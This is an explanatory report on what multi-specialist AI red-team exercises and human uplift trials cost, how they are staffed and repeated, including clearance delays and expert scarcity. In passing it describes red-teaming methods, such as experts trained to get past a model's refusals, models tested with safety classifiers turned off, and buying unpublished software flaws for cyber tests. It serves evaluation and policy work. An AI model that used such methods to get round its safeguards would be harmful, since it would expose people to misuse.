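# Cost, staffing and repeatability of AI red-team exercises that need several kinds of specialist

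## What is a multi-specialist red-team exercise, and what does it require?

AI red-teaming means testing an AI model by acting as an adversary. Testers try to get harmful or forbidden output from the model, or to find out what harm a person could do with its help. The name comes from American military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy against a "blue team". It reached AI through cybersecurity, where red teams break into a network to find its weak points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse".

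Many red-team exercises need no special knowledge. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published works on AI red-teaming and found testers ranging from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, with time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. A multi-specialist exercise is among the more demanding kinds because its scenario or scoring needs experts from two or more fields at once, for example a biologist and a counter-terrorism analyst. These subject-matter experts have advanced training or long practice in the field under test. Some are also cleared experts, whom a government has authorised to see classified information.

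### Benchmarks, red teams and trials

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts the testing of severe misuse risks into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. The usual automated assessment is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer gives the model and scores. One virology benchmark that Zhang describes has 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists. Writing them took scarce expertise, but running them again on the next model takes little beyond computing time. However, a fixed question set captures little of the back-and-forth of real misuse, in which a person asks, tries and asks again.

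A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to work with or without an AI model. Those without it form the control group and usually have only internet search. The trial measures uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the term because it presupposes a gain, when access to a model can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The term is still used, even when the measured effect is zero or negative.

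An expert who gets a dangerous answer out of a model proves that the model can produce it but, unlike a trial, doesn't show how often ordinary users would get the same answer or whether they could do anything with it. Failing to get one proves little. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) therefore treats a red-team result as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, and warns against reading it as an assurance of safety. Many results are even harder to interpret because they lack a comparison. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports rarely show what the same people could have done with ordinary web search.

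Red-teaming overlaps with other kinds of evaluation. Some red-team exercises assign their teams at random, so they are also small trials. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated red-teaming blurs the line with safety benchmarking, and automated methods now dominate the literature, appearing in 190 of the 228 works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Participants at a workshop that CSET held in December 2024 acknowledged that the field had no agreed best practices. The price or duration of "a red-team exercise" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who took part and what they did.

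### Why one scenario may need several fields

A serious plan to cause harm involves a series of tasks that call for different skills. Somebody has to obtain materials, do technical work, move people or equipment, and avoid getting caught, all with limited money and help. A microbiologist can judge whether a laboratory step would work but has no special ability to judge whether the purchases for it would have alerted the police. A former investigator can assess the purchases but not the laboratory work. If either misjudges a step, the verdict on the whole plan can be wrong.

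Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) notes that causing harm often takes a chain of many accurate pieces of information, not just one alarming output. There is also some evidence that scores can differ between specialisms. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had separate panels score the science and the tradecraft of plans. In the chemical domain, the model improved the tradecraft scores of revised plans but not their science scores, so a panel of chemists alone would have missed the improvement.

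Cyber risks are similar. CSET points out that the help an attacker gets from a model depends on the attacker's skill, how the attacker uses the model, and the network under attack. Testing the model by itself leaves out the network. An exercise about an attack on a power station therefore needs someone who knows how power stations run.

An alternative is to test each field separately, which is easier to schedule and keeps sensitive knowledge in smaller groups. Amazon has done this. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) lists Deloitte as the outside tester for biology, the consultancy Nemesys Insights for radiological and nuclear risks, and a Carnegie Mellon University research group for chemistry. Separate tests are probably enough for a harm that stays inside one field. When a harm spans several fields, though, each expert may assume that another expert's step has worked. A model with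 broad knowledge might also help most where the fields meet, by explaining one field to a person trained in another. How much it does so in practice is an open question that separate tests will not answer.

### The stages of an exercise

Anthropic's 2023 post is an early public description of how to run red-team exercises with experts. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity specialists, who learned to converse with the model, get past its refusals and assess its answers. Anthropic wrote that subject experts and model experts would generally need to spend a combined 100 hours or more working closely with a model. One person working full-time would take two and a half weeks to complete 100 hours, which cover only the probing and not the research plan written beforehand.

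The company already wanted to avoid paying for all those hours again. An important objective was to build automated tests from the experts' knowledge so that others could repeat the work at scale. Such tests contain sensitive information, so the company would need to find trusted third parties and protect the material well. The post is better evidence about method than about risk, because it is a company's account of its own work in a single field, withholds the detailed findings, and lists a comparison with a search engine among the experiments still to run.

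A multi-specialist exercise goes through broadly the same steps with more people at each. It begins with a threat scenario, in which designers decide who the imagined adversary is, what that adversary wants, and what money, time and skill are available. Zhang proposes fixing six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, finance and time horizon. Zhang also surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers, which vary in how precisely they describe the adversary. One specifies an undergraduate-level attacker with three months and a million dollars of computing. Others use only a label, "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and several describe no adversary. Without a specific adversary, designers cannot tell which specialists to hire.

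Designers also write the players' instructions, and the wording can affect the results. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks using 45 versions of a set of instructions, and the success rate varied with the length of the text, how precisely it named the harm, and whether it gave examples. The attackers in that experiment were AI models, and human experts may be less sensitive to wording, but a team that rewrites its instructions between two runs is still changing the test.

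The organisers next recruit and vet players and scorers. Players act as the adversary. They may be experts, if the aim is to find the limit of what the model can do, or novices, if the aim is to measure uplift. Scorers judge the results and should not have been players. The organisers check each person's identity and qualifications, and their clearance if the scenario involves classified matters. Each added field has its own standard for who counts as qualified.

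Before the exercise starts, the organisers need security and ethics approval. Security staff decide where the work happens, who may read the output, and how to store or destroy it. Anthropic, for instance, gave its experts a purpose-built secure interface to a model without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered its public products. An ethics board would ask about consent and about the welfare of people who spend days planning imaginary atrocities. Public accounts seldom describe this stage, so it is hard to say how long it takes. A joint exercise may well face a stricter review than separate exercises in each specialty would, because a complete plan can be more sensitive than any one expert's contribution.

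During the exercise, facilitators keep time, solve technical problems, make sure that the teams record their work, and check that the control group does not use a chatbot. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that participants in laboratory studies need direct observation while they attempt the protocol, for safety as well as for data. The developer has to supply a model snapshot, a version that it keeps unchanged so that every team faces the same model and somebody can repeat the test later.

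Adjudication means scoring what the teams produced and settling disagreements between scorers. Even good scorers disagree, and Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, a follow-up from March 2025, describes the conclusions of its expert red-teamers as mixed. In one of the small controlled studies in the same post, the model gave novices some uplift, but even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Catching such mistakes takes a qualified reader. An automated grader, an AI model that scores outputs against a written rubric, can do part of the reading, but experts still have to write the rubric and check the grader. In a joint exercise, the scorers must also decide whether the parts of a plan fit together.

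Then the organisers write a report, usually for the developer or a government. Outsiders tend to get only a few lines in a system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model. CSET finds this secrecy understandable because the data is proprietary and revealing how a company tests its software is a security risk, but the lack of detail leaves the next team with little to reuse.

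The last stage is to repeat the exercise, because developers keep changing their models. The time between one release and the next is called the release cycle. The scenario, rubric and secure workspace are fixed costs, paid once for each design. The recurring costs, paid again for each model or run, are mostly for the players' and scorers' time.

### How a second and third field multiply the roles

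The invented example below assumes four teams, each with one player from every field. Each field also supplies a designer, two scorers, and a reserve scorer who steps in when the two disagree. For each pair of fields, one reviewer checks that the parts of a plan fit together.

| Role | One field | Two fields | Three fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Players | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Scorers | 2 | 4 | 6 |
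| Reserve scorers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reviewers of the joins | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Facilitators | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model expert | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Security and ethics lead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **21** | **31** |

As an exercise grows from one field to two to three, the posts that call for a subject-matter expert rise from 8 to 17 to 27, while the support staff stay at four. With novices as players, there are fewer expert posts (4, 9 and 15), but they grow faster in proportion. Expert posts increase faster than the number of fields because each join between two fields needs its own reviewer, and two fields have one join, three have three, and four would have six. Each of these reviewers needs a working knowledge of both fields, and such people are harder to find than specialists in one.

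Organisers can reduce the number of people they need by sharing some specialists across domains, as Gupta and colleagues did with one pool of operational experts for four domains. Giving one person two jobs does not reduce the number much, because a designer who knows the expected answer makes a poor player, and a player cannot fairly score a rival team.

### How much is public

A partial search found no published exercise that combines several fields in a single scenario, but one may exist, and the search would not have found classified work. The closest public example is the study by Gupta and colleagues, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning but ran the four as separate scenarios in parallel. The record is also narrow. Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies with human participants, including their own, and nine of these dealt only or mainly with biology,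 among them the RAND Corporation's 2024 exercise with planning teams.

Governments have the means to do more. According to NIST, the US standards agency, a taskforce called TRAINS has members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and its tasks include joint red-teaming exercises. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported in May 2026 that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, and that its agreements with developers allow evaluators from across the taskforce to take part in testing in classified settings. Neither account gives the cost or findings of a joint exercise.

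Large public events are a looser analogue. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses three of them, including a 2024 pilot in which volunteers of many backgrounds tried to break the safeguards of three language models. The organisers wanted a variety of testers, but their scenarios did not require different specialists, such as a physicist and a police officer, to solve one problem together.

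Most of the evidence on cost, staffing and repeatability therefore comes from exercises that covered one field, or several fields separately. Figures from these exercises probably understate what a joint exercise with the same number of teams would need, because they leave out the work of combining the fields.

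## What does one exercise cost, and which costs come back each time?

The best-documented cost is for a biology trial that needed specialists from only one field. Defence wargames are more like a joint exercise involving several kinds of specialist, but their costs are poorly documented. Together, they suggest that a joint exercise would cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. The trial also gives some idea of which costs would recur when the next model is tested.

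### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written biology tests. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, tested whether the same models would help beginners do laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters for dangerous questions) switched off.

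*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks from June to August 2025. Participants worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocol. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

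Much of the staffing went into keeping the comparison fair, and a count of players and scorers would miss most of it. An independent statistician assigned people to groups. Two coordinators who knew the assignments carried samples to scorers who did not. A separate committee of three decided who had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the protocol, and an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design and authorised publication.

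Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. At nearly every intermediate step, more of the AI group got that far. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Mid-2025 models are therefore unlikely to give novices a very large benefit, but the results are compatible with a moderate benefit or none.

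Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed its main result, which is imprecise because so few people succeeded. The designers had expected 18.8% to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. At the control group's actual success rate, the chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds was about 36%. By the standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would have required well over 400 people per group, more than five times as many as took part.

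Forecasters shared the designers' optimism. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters closest, at 8% and 16%, but the groups are too small for the ranking to be very reliable. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, nine raised it and thirty kept it the same, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

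The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's dedicated work for more than a year, according to Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors, so he is well placed to know the total, but he gives no breakdown. It is unclear whether the sum includes the team's salaries or the help with space, equipment and recruitment that outside companies provided, according to the paper. The total works out to about $12,400 per participant.

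### Are benchmarks cheaper?

Righetti compares the cost of the trial with that of two biology benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the 322-question benchmark mentioned earlier, cost an estimated $0.4 million. LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills such as reading figures and planning experiments, cost $2.9 million. On these figures, the trial, with 153 people in a laboratory, cost less than LAB-Bench.

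The figure for LAB-Bench is probably too high. It matches a $2,946,250 grant to FutureHouse, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, but Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* lists a broader purpose, creating benchmarks for biology research over two years. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates the award to March 2024. LAB-Bench came out that July, so much of the money may have gone to later work.

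The $0.4 million figure for VCT may be too low. It works out at about $1,200 per question, which is plausible for specialist writing and checking, but a benchmark also needs human scores to compare the models with. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a separate $37,000 grant to measure how a group of experts performs on VCT. Open Philanthropy also recommended $4 million over three years for the general running of SecureBio, which built the test. A project budget of $0.4 million is easier to achieve when another grant covers the organisation's running costs.

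Benchmarks are cheap to run again, but Righetti points out that they lose much of their value for safety once models outperform experts, which now tends to happen within months. OpenAI's o3 was already outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, about when VCT appeared. If a benchmark provides reassurance for only six months, replacing it twice a year would cost a total of $0.8 million for one like VCT, or $5.8 million at the figure given for LAB-Bench. Two trials a year at the full Active Site price would cost $3.8 million.

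This argument is sound for ruling out danger but weaker for tracking progress, because a benchmark that models have beaten can still show which of them is better until scores approach the maximum. Trial results also go out of date. Two new models became available to Active Site's participants before the eight weeks were over. But the laboratory tasks can be reused, because success rates of 5% to 7% leave plenty of room for later models to raise them, so the same design could remain useful for several years.

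### What defence wargames cost

A wargame is a closer analogue for a multi-specialist exercise than a laboratory trial is, because it asks people from different organisations to make decisions in one scenario. A Navy logistics game in May 2022 had more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of typical games at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. This range is an informed impression, because the article also says there is no clear accounting of these costs. The article dates from soon after the first wave of image and text generators, and it argues for replacing some human players with AI. One of its three authors worked for Scale AI, an AI company with a federal business, which had an interest in making conventional games look expensive.

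Better evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. For *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), GAO asked 42 defence organisations what they had spent on wargames in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Thirty-five gave figures, totalling at least $279 million. GAO warns that this is "not a comprehensive or reliable cost calculation", since the organisations do not have to budget for wargames or track their spending on them. For example, the Joint Staff's gaming division uses salaried staff and doesn't record the hours they spend on each game, and European Command doesn't know what share of its contractors' time goes on wargames.

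The GAO report describes a Pentagon fund with $10 million a year for wargames on senior leaders' priorities, which mostly makes awards of $200,000 to $500,000. According to officials, 60% of the money goes to research centres that design and run games, and the rest is for other expenses such as travel. These awards support the lower end of the CSIS range, but they probably don't cover the salaries of the officers and officials who play. An AI developer that borrowed government experts for a red-team exercise could report a low cost for the same reason.

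Classified work also needs a secure building. GAO describes a wargaming centre the Marine Corps was building in Virginia at a projected cost of $79 million, partly because a shortage of secure rooms was limiting its most classified games. Officials expected the centre to double the number of games they could run. No AI exercise would have to cover a cost like that alone, but an organiser without access to such a building would have to rent, borrow or build something smaller.

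### Spreading the fixed cost

Whether an exercise is affordable depends on how much of the cost the organisers must pay again. A simple formula separates the two parts:

**cost per model tested = F/m + v**

The average cost per model is F/m + v, where F is the fixed cost of the design, m is the number of models the organisers test before the design needs replacing, and v is the recurring cost for each model. Testing more models reduces F/m, but the cost per model never falls below v.

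Righetti says that most of the trial's costs were fixed but doesn't give a percentage. If we assume a fixed share of 80%, only to illustrate the formula, the fixed cost F is $1.52 million and the recurring cost v is $0.38 million per model. Testing one model then costs the full $1.9 million. Testing four costs $0.76 million per model, made up of $0.38 million for the design and $0.38 million in recurring costs. The table shows how much the cost per model depends on the assumed share.

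| Models tested | 50% fixed | 80% fixed | 95% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.90 million | $1.90 million | $1.90 million |
| 2 | $1.43 million | $1.14 million | $1.00 million |
| 4 | $1.19 million | $0.76 million | $0.55 million |
| 10 | $1.05 million | $0.53 million | $0.28 million |

Once participants are in place, it is easy to give them another AI model, which is why Righetti thinks most costs are fixed. But this does not produce a separate result for the added model. Active Site's participants could switch freely between three companies' products, and the trial measured the effect of having all of them. Comparing four models would require four AI groups, although they could share one control group.

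Participants' pay gives a rough idea of what an extra group costs. People attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, or about 22,600 paid hours across the trial. Hong and colleagues do not give the hourly rate, but at an assumed $20, wages for both groups would be about $450,000, or 24% of the total, before bonuses, laboratory supplies and staff time. One additional AI group would cost about $230,000 in wages.

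Testing a model released after the trial has ended costs more, because people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices. The organisers would have to recruit a new AI group and probably a new control group too, since the internet and people's skills also change. The 80% assumption looks optimistic for a full repeat, because the recurring costs would include at least both groups' wages, the materials, the scoring and the staff who run the sessions.

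Using the models is a small expense in some exercises and a large one in others. The heaviest user in the Active Site trial used 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments developers count to measure use) in eight weeks, which is little by commercial standards. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that a single METR investigation of a hacking incident used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. That investigation was not a red-team exercise, but it shows that computing can be a major recurring cost when AI systems do much of the work.

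### Why experts raise the recurring cost

Most results in the Active Site trial were cheap to score because instruments counted cells and measured DNA, and staff could judge the readings against a numerical threshold. Instruments can't score written plans, so qualified people have to read a new set for every model.

In the study by Gupta and colleagues, about 500 participants produced roughly 700 plans across four domains, because one group in each domain wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan, which required at least 2,800 expert readings. Up to two more experts scored a plan when the first scores were far apart. Gupta and colleagues say that the reliance on experts brings "significant cost and scalability constraints". They also had to test again after Amazon strengthened the model's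 safeguards, so the recurring costs can arise twice for a single model.

Expert players add to the recurring cost. Excluding its designers, whose work is a fixed cost, the invented exercise in the previous section needed 7 expert posts for one field, 15 for two and 24 for three. Assuming each expert worked 40 hours at $150 an hour, the fees for each model would be $42,000, $90,000 and $144,000. Going from one field to three would more than triple these recurring fees, even with the same number of teams. Travel, secure accommodation and the time experts spend waiting for one another would cost extra.

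A high v also weakens the main argument for reusing a design. If expert players and scorers raised the recurring cost in the earlier example from $0.38 million to $1 million, and the fixed cost stayed at $1.52 million, testing four models would cost $1.38 million each instead of $0.76 million. Even with a hundred models, each test would cost more than $1 million.

Some exercises also use up expensive materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that EquiStamp, which builds AI evaluations, had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments help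 bid up prices. Ten would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million, about as much as several of the Pentagon's wargame awards.

Testers can reuse an unpublished flaw until the software's maker fixes it or details reach the public and perhaps the next model's training data. Then they need another, so the cost recurs. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the purchase price, but the testers wouldn't know in advance what there was to find, so a failure would be hard to interpret. It would also mean letting a model attack software that people are using.

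### Is money or talent the main barrier?

Righetti argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of talented people, particularly those good at operations, and that cost matters less than people assume. His account of the work makes this plausible. Before the first session, the team had to design and pilot the tasks, get an ethics board's approval and recruit 153 people who could attend five days a week. Much of that is project management, which a biologist may never have learned.

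Interviews with other organisers also suggest that the field is small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run or were running uplift studies in biology and other subjects. Ten had worked on only one such study. When the researchers asked for further names, they often heard ones already on their list of 53, which suggests that the list covered most of the field. The pool may have grown since then, but people who have completed two or three trials are probably still rare.

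Wargaming has had decades and far more money to develop its workforce, and it still has shortages. Officials at the Naval War College told GAO they had the resources to meet about 40% of the demand for their games. Eight of the eleven US combatant commands, which plan and direct military operations, said they lacked the resources they needed. Several organisations had trouble finding qualified people to play the adversary. These players usually come from the intelligence agencies and already have many other games to attend. But GAO counts both people and money as resources, so these answers only partly support Righetti.

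Money also seems to be short. The Pentagon's wargaming fund turns down about half of its requests. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps finance AI safety research, says the projects were chosen from over 100 proposals. One grant went to Nemesys Insights, the consultancy that worked with Amazon, for a study that includes human uplift. Some rejected proposals may have been weak, so these numbers don't prove that good exercises went unfunded, but they do show that more teams want to do this kind of work than funders are paying for.

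Righetti could also be wrong to generalize from his own experience. The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity charity Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation backed his trial, and a team that never found funders would have drawn a different lesson. He was also using his post to recruit for Active Site. Neither point makes him wrong about novice trials. A price of $1.9 million is small for a leading AI developer, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* shows that companies can support such work through a common body. The Forum helped pay for both VCT and the trial.

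The two barriers are hard to separate because experienced staff need steady pay. A grant for one study supports a team until the study ends, and then its members may leave for other jobs, taking what they have learned with them. Righetti proposes pooling efforts and building dedicated teams, which would turn part of each exercise's cost into a permanent payroll. This would probably work for operations staff within a year or two, since many industries have capable project managers who can learn what else the job requires.

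A larger budget can attract more of the existing subject-matter experts, but training a new one takes years, and organisers who all raise the fees they offer at once may only outbid each other. Righetti expects studies of expert teams to be substantially harder than his own, because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for prospective research fellows, lists expert uplift only among the areas the nonprofit is considering, and its $1.9 million figure is for testing novices.

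## Why are cleared experts scarce, and what would enlarge the supply?

Experts need a security clearance to take part in an exercise involving classified information, and American contractors now wait an average of six and a half to eight months for one. A joint exercise needs people from every field in the same weeks, so a shortage in one field can delay the whole exercise.

### What a clearance is and when an exercise needs one

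A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. The main American levels are Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information, requires a separate approval. Even with a clearance, a person may see a particular piece of classified information only if they need it for their work.

Investigators interview the applicant, relatives, friends, neighbours and past employers. Only US citizens are eligible for a security clearance, although a foreigner can sometimes get limited access by another route. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the citizenship rule excludes a significant share of the AI experts in the United States. Some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others may disregard use that ended several years ago.

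Cleared experts are useful partly because of what they know about real threats. An intelligence analyst may have seen what a real group tried to buy and how the police found out. With that knowledge, a designer can write a more realistic scenario, and a scorer can recognise a plan that the authorities would probably stop. An uncleared expert has to rely on court records, academic studies and the news.

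Results can also become sensitive when combined. US rules allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new, and a joint exercise creates such collections on purpose. Even the scores could be sensitive, because a list of the steps where a model helped most would be useful to a hostile reader. If officials classified the results halfway through the exercise, uncleared players might lose access to their own work.

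Cautious organisers may therefore ask for more clearances than they turn out to need. *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommends this for government teams that respond to AI emergencies, since nobody can know in advance which secrets an emergency will involve. The advice fits red-team exercises less well, because their designers write the scenario months ahead and can work out who needs access to what.

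### How long vetting takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most American background investigations. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported the agency's latest average times for contractors applying for the first time:

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
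| **Total** | **197** | **243** |

The decision now takes longer than the investigation, which limits how much time one common proposal, paying for more investigators, could save. Halving the investigation time would reduce the total time for a Top Secret clearance only from 243 days to about 195.

These figures look worse than earlier ones partly because the agency used to average only the fastest 90% of cases and now includes them all. For the fastest 90%, ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave an average of 156 days for a contractor's Secret clearance in March. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*, which covers government employees as well as contractors, gave 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret in the last quarter of 2025, also for the fastest 90%.

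The old method is especially misleading when an exercise needs a whole team. If eight people apply and each has a one-in-ten chance of being among the slowest tenth of cases, there is a 43% chance that none of them will be. For the 27 expert posts in the hypothetical three-field exercise described earlier, the chance is 6%. Organisers who start with uncleared people should allow time for slow cases or recruit spares.

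It is hard to tell whether the wait is getting shorter. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 shows that investigation times for Top Secret and similar cases had fallen from 157 days to 60, again counting only the fastest 90%. But the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000, which could lengthen waits later. GAO found that 86% of the older timeliness data it checked was inaccurate, a third of it by 20% or more. Officials say they corrected the main error for data from fiscal 2025 onwards.

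The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers undergoing vetting start their jobs on a preliminary decision, before the full process ends. An interim clearance works similarly and can save several months. However, experts consulted for *Building AI Surge Capacity* said that some agencies' restrictions leave interim holders with little they can do. An interim clearance might be enough for a player who sees only the scenario, but not for a scorer who needs intelligence files.

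People who already hold a clearance may still have to wait when they move to another agency. According to the council, transfers within the Department of War take about two days, but the same experts described waits of weeks or months between agencies. These delays are a particular problem for a multi-specialist exercise because its nuclear engineers, cyber operators and counter-terrorism analysts probably work for different agencies.

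Clearances also lapse when a contractor has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months, so a biologist cleared for one exercise could need a new clearance before the next. The fee is a minor obstacle. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency a little over $5,000, or roughly $135,000 for 27 people, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site trial.

Britain appears to clear people faster than the United States. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) lists targets of 25 days for 85% of routine Security Checks and 95 days for 85% of the more thorough Developed Vetting cases. The vetting service was then missing both targets badly, and in April 2022 it completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases on time. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *United Kingdom Security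 Vetting* (2025), that the service was now meeting all its targets. He repeated this in *Defence* (2026) and added that the government does not disclose detailed performance data. If the targets are unchanged, most British experts can get the higher clearance in about three months. The American average of eight months includes the slowest cases, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### How the pool shrinks

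Clearance is only one of several requirements that shrink the pool of available experts. In an invented example, a country has 400 biologists who know enough to take part in an exercise. One in ten has a clearance, which leaves 40, and a fifth of those are free in the chosen fortnight, which leaves eight. Two of the eight have a conflict of interest, perhaps because they advise the company whose model is under test or own its shares, so only six can take part.

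The same filters apply to the other two fields, but a larger share of their specialists hold a clearance (40% of nuclear engineers and 80% of counter-terrorism analysts) because more of them work for governments. The last row shows the posts in the three-field exercise described earlier, which needs a designer, four players, two scorers and a reserve scorer from each field.

| | Biology | Nuclear engineering | Counter-terrorism |
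|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the field | 400 | 200 | 150 |
| With a clearance | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Also free that fortnight | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Also without a conflict | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| **Posts to fill** | **8** | **8** | **8** |

The exercise can't go ahead as planned because it is two biologists short, even though 36 people are available for 24 posts across the three fields. The ten spare counter-terrorism analysts can't replace the missing biologists. Biology starts with the most experts and ends with the fewest available, so the size of a profession is a poor guide to how many of its members an organiser can use.

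Scheduling makes the shortage of experts worse. Suppose organisers recruited enough people for each field to be fully staffed in half of the year's 26 fortnights. An exercise in one field could then run in any of 13 fortnights, but an exercise that needed three fields could run in only about three, if the fields' calendars were unrelated. It helps that designers and scorers can work at other times, but players who have to build a plan together must be available at the same time.

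Reviewers who can check that the parts of a plan fit together are even scarcer. If two of the 40 cleared biologists also understood nuclear engineering, and each had a 15% chance of being free and without a conflict of interest in a given fortnight, the organisers would have at least one such reviewer in about 28% of fortnights. They may have to choose the reviewer first and then set dates that suit that person.

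Rules on conflicts of interest are strictest for people who join the government, even briefly. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares or options, and few people would sell these for two weeks of public service. The government can appoint such people as Special Government Employees, who can serve up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser rules. It can also hire them through a contractor, which makes recruitment easier because the rules for federal employees generally don't apply to contractors' staff. However, a scorer with shares in the developer would still have the same reason to favour its model.

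### What a small pool does to the evidence

A trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how little researchers can prove with a very small group. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups of five. Both groups had the internet, and one also had OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, each person tried to insert a gene into harmless bacteria, make the bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, and prepare a sample for testing.

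On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished, so the gap shrank from two people to one. Laboratory tests then confirmed the right protein in samples from three people with the model and two without it.

None of these differences is close to statistical significance. If the model made no difference, chance would give the AI group a lead at least as large as the first one about a quarter of the time. With five people in each group, a standard test reaches significance only if the gap is at least four, for example four successes against none. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small for significant results. They also found the task too easy to separate the groups well, since most of the control group eventually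 finished, and experts helped anyone who got stuck.

In July, Los Alamos National Laboratory's publicity article *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The December paper said only that the results were consistent with uplift, so a reader of the July article could easily have mistaken the pilot study for a demonstration of uplift.

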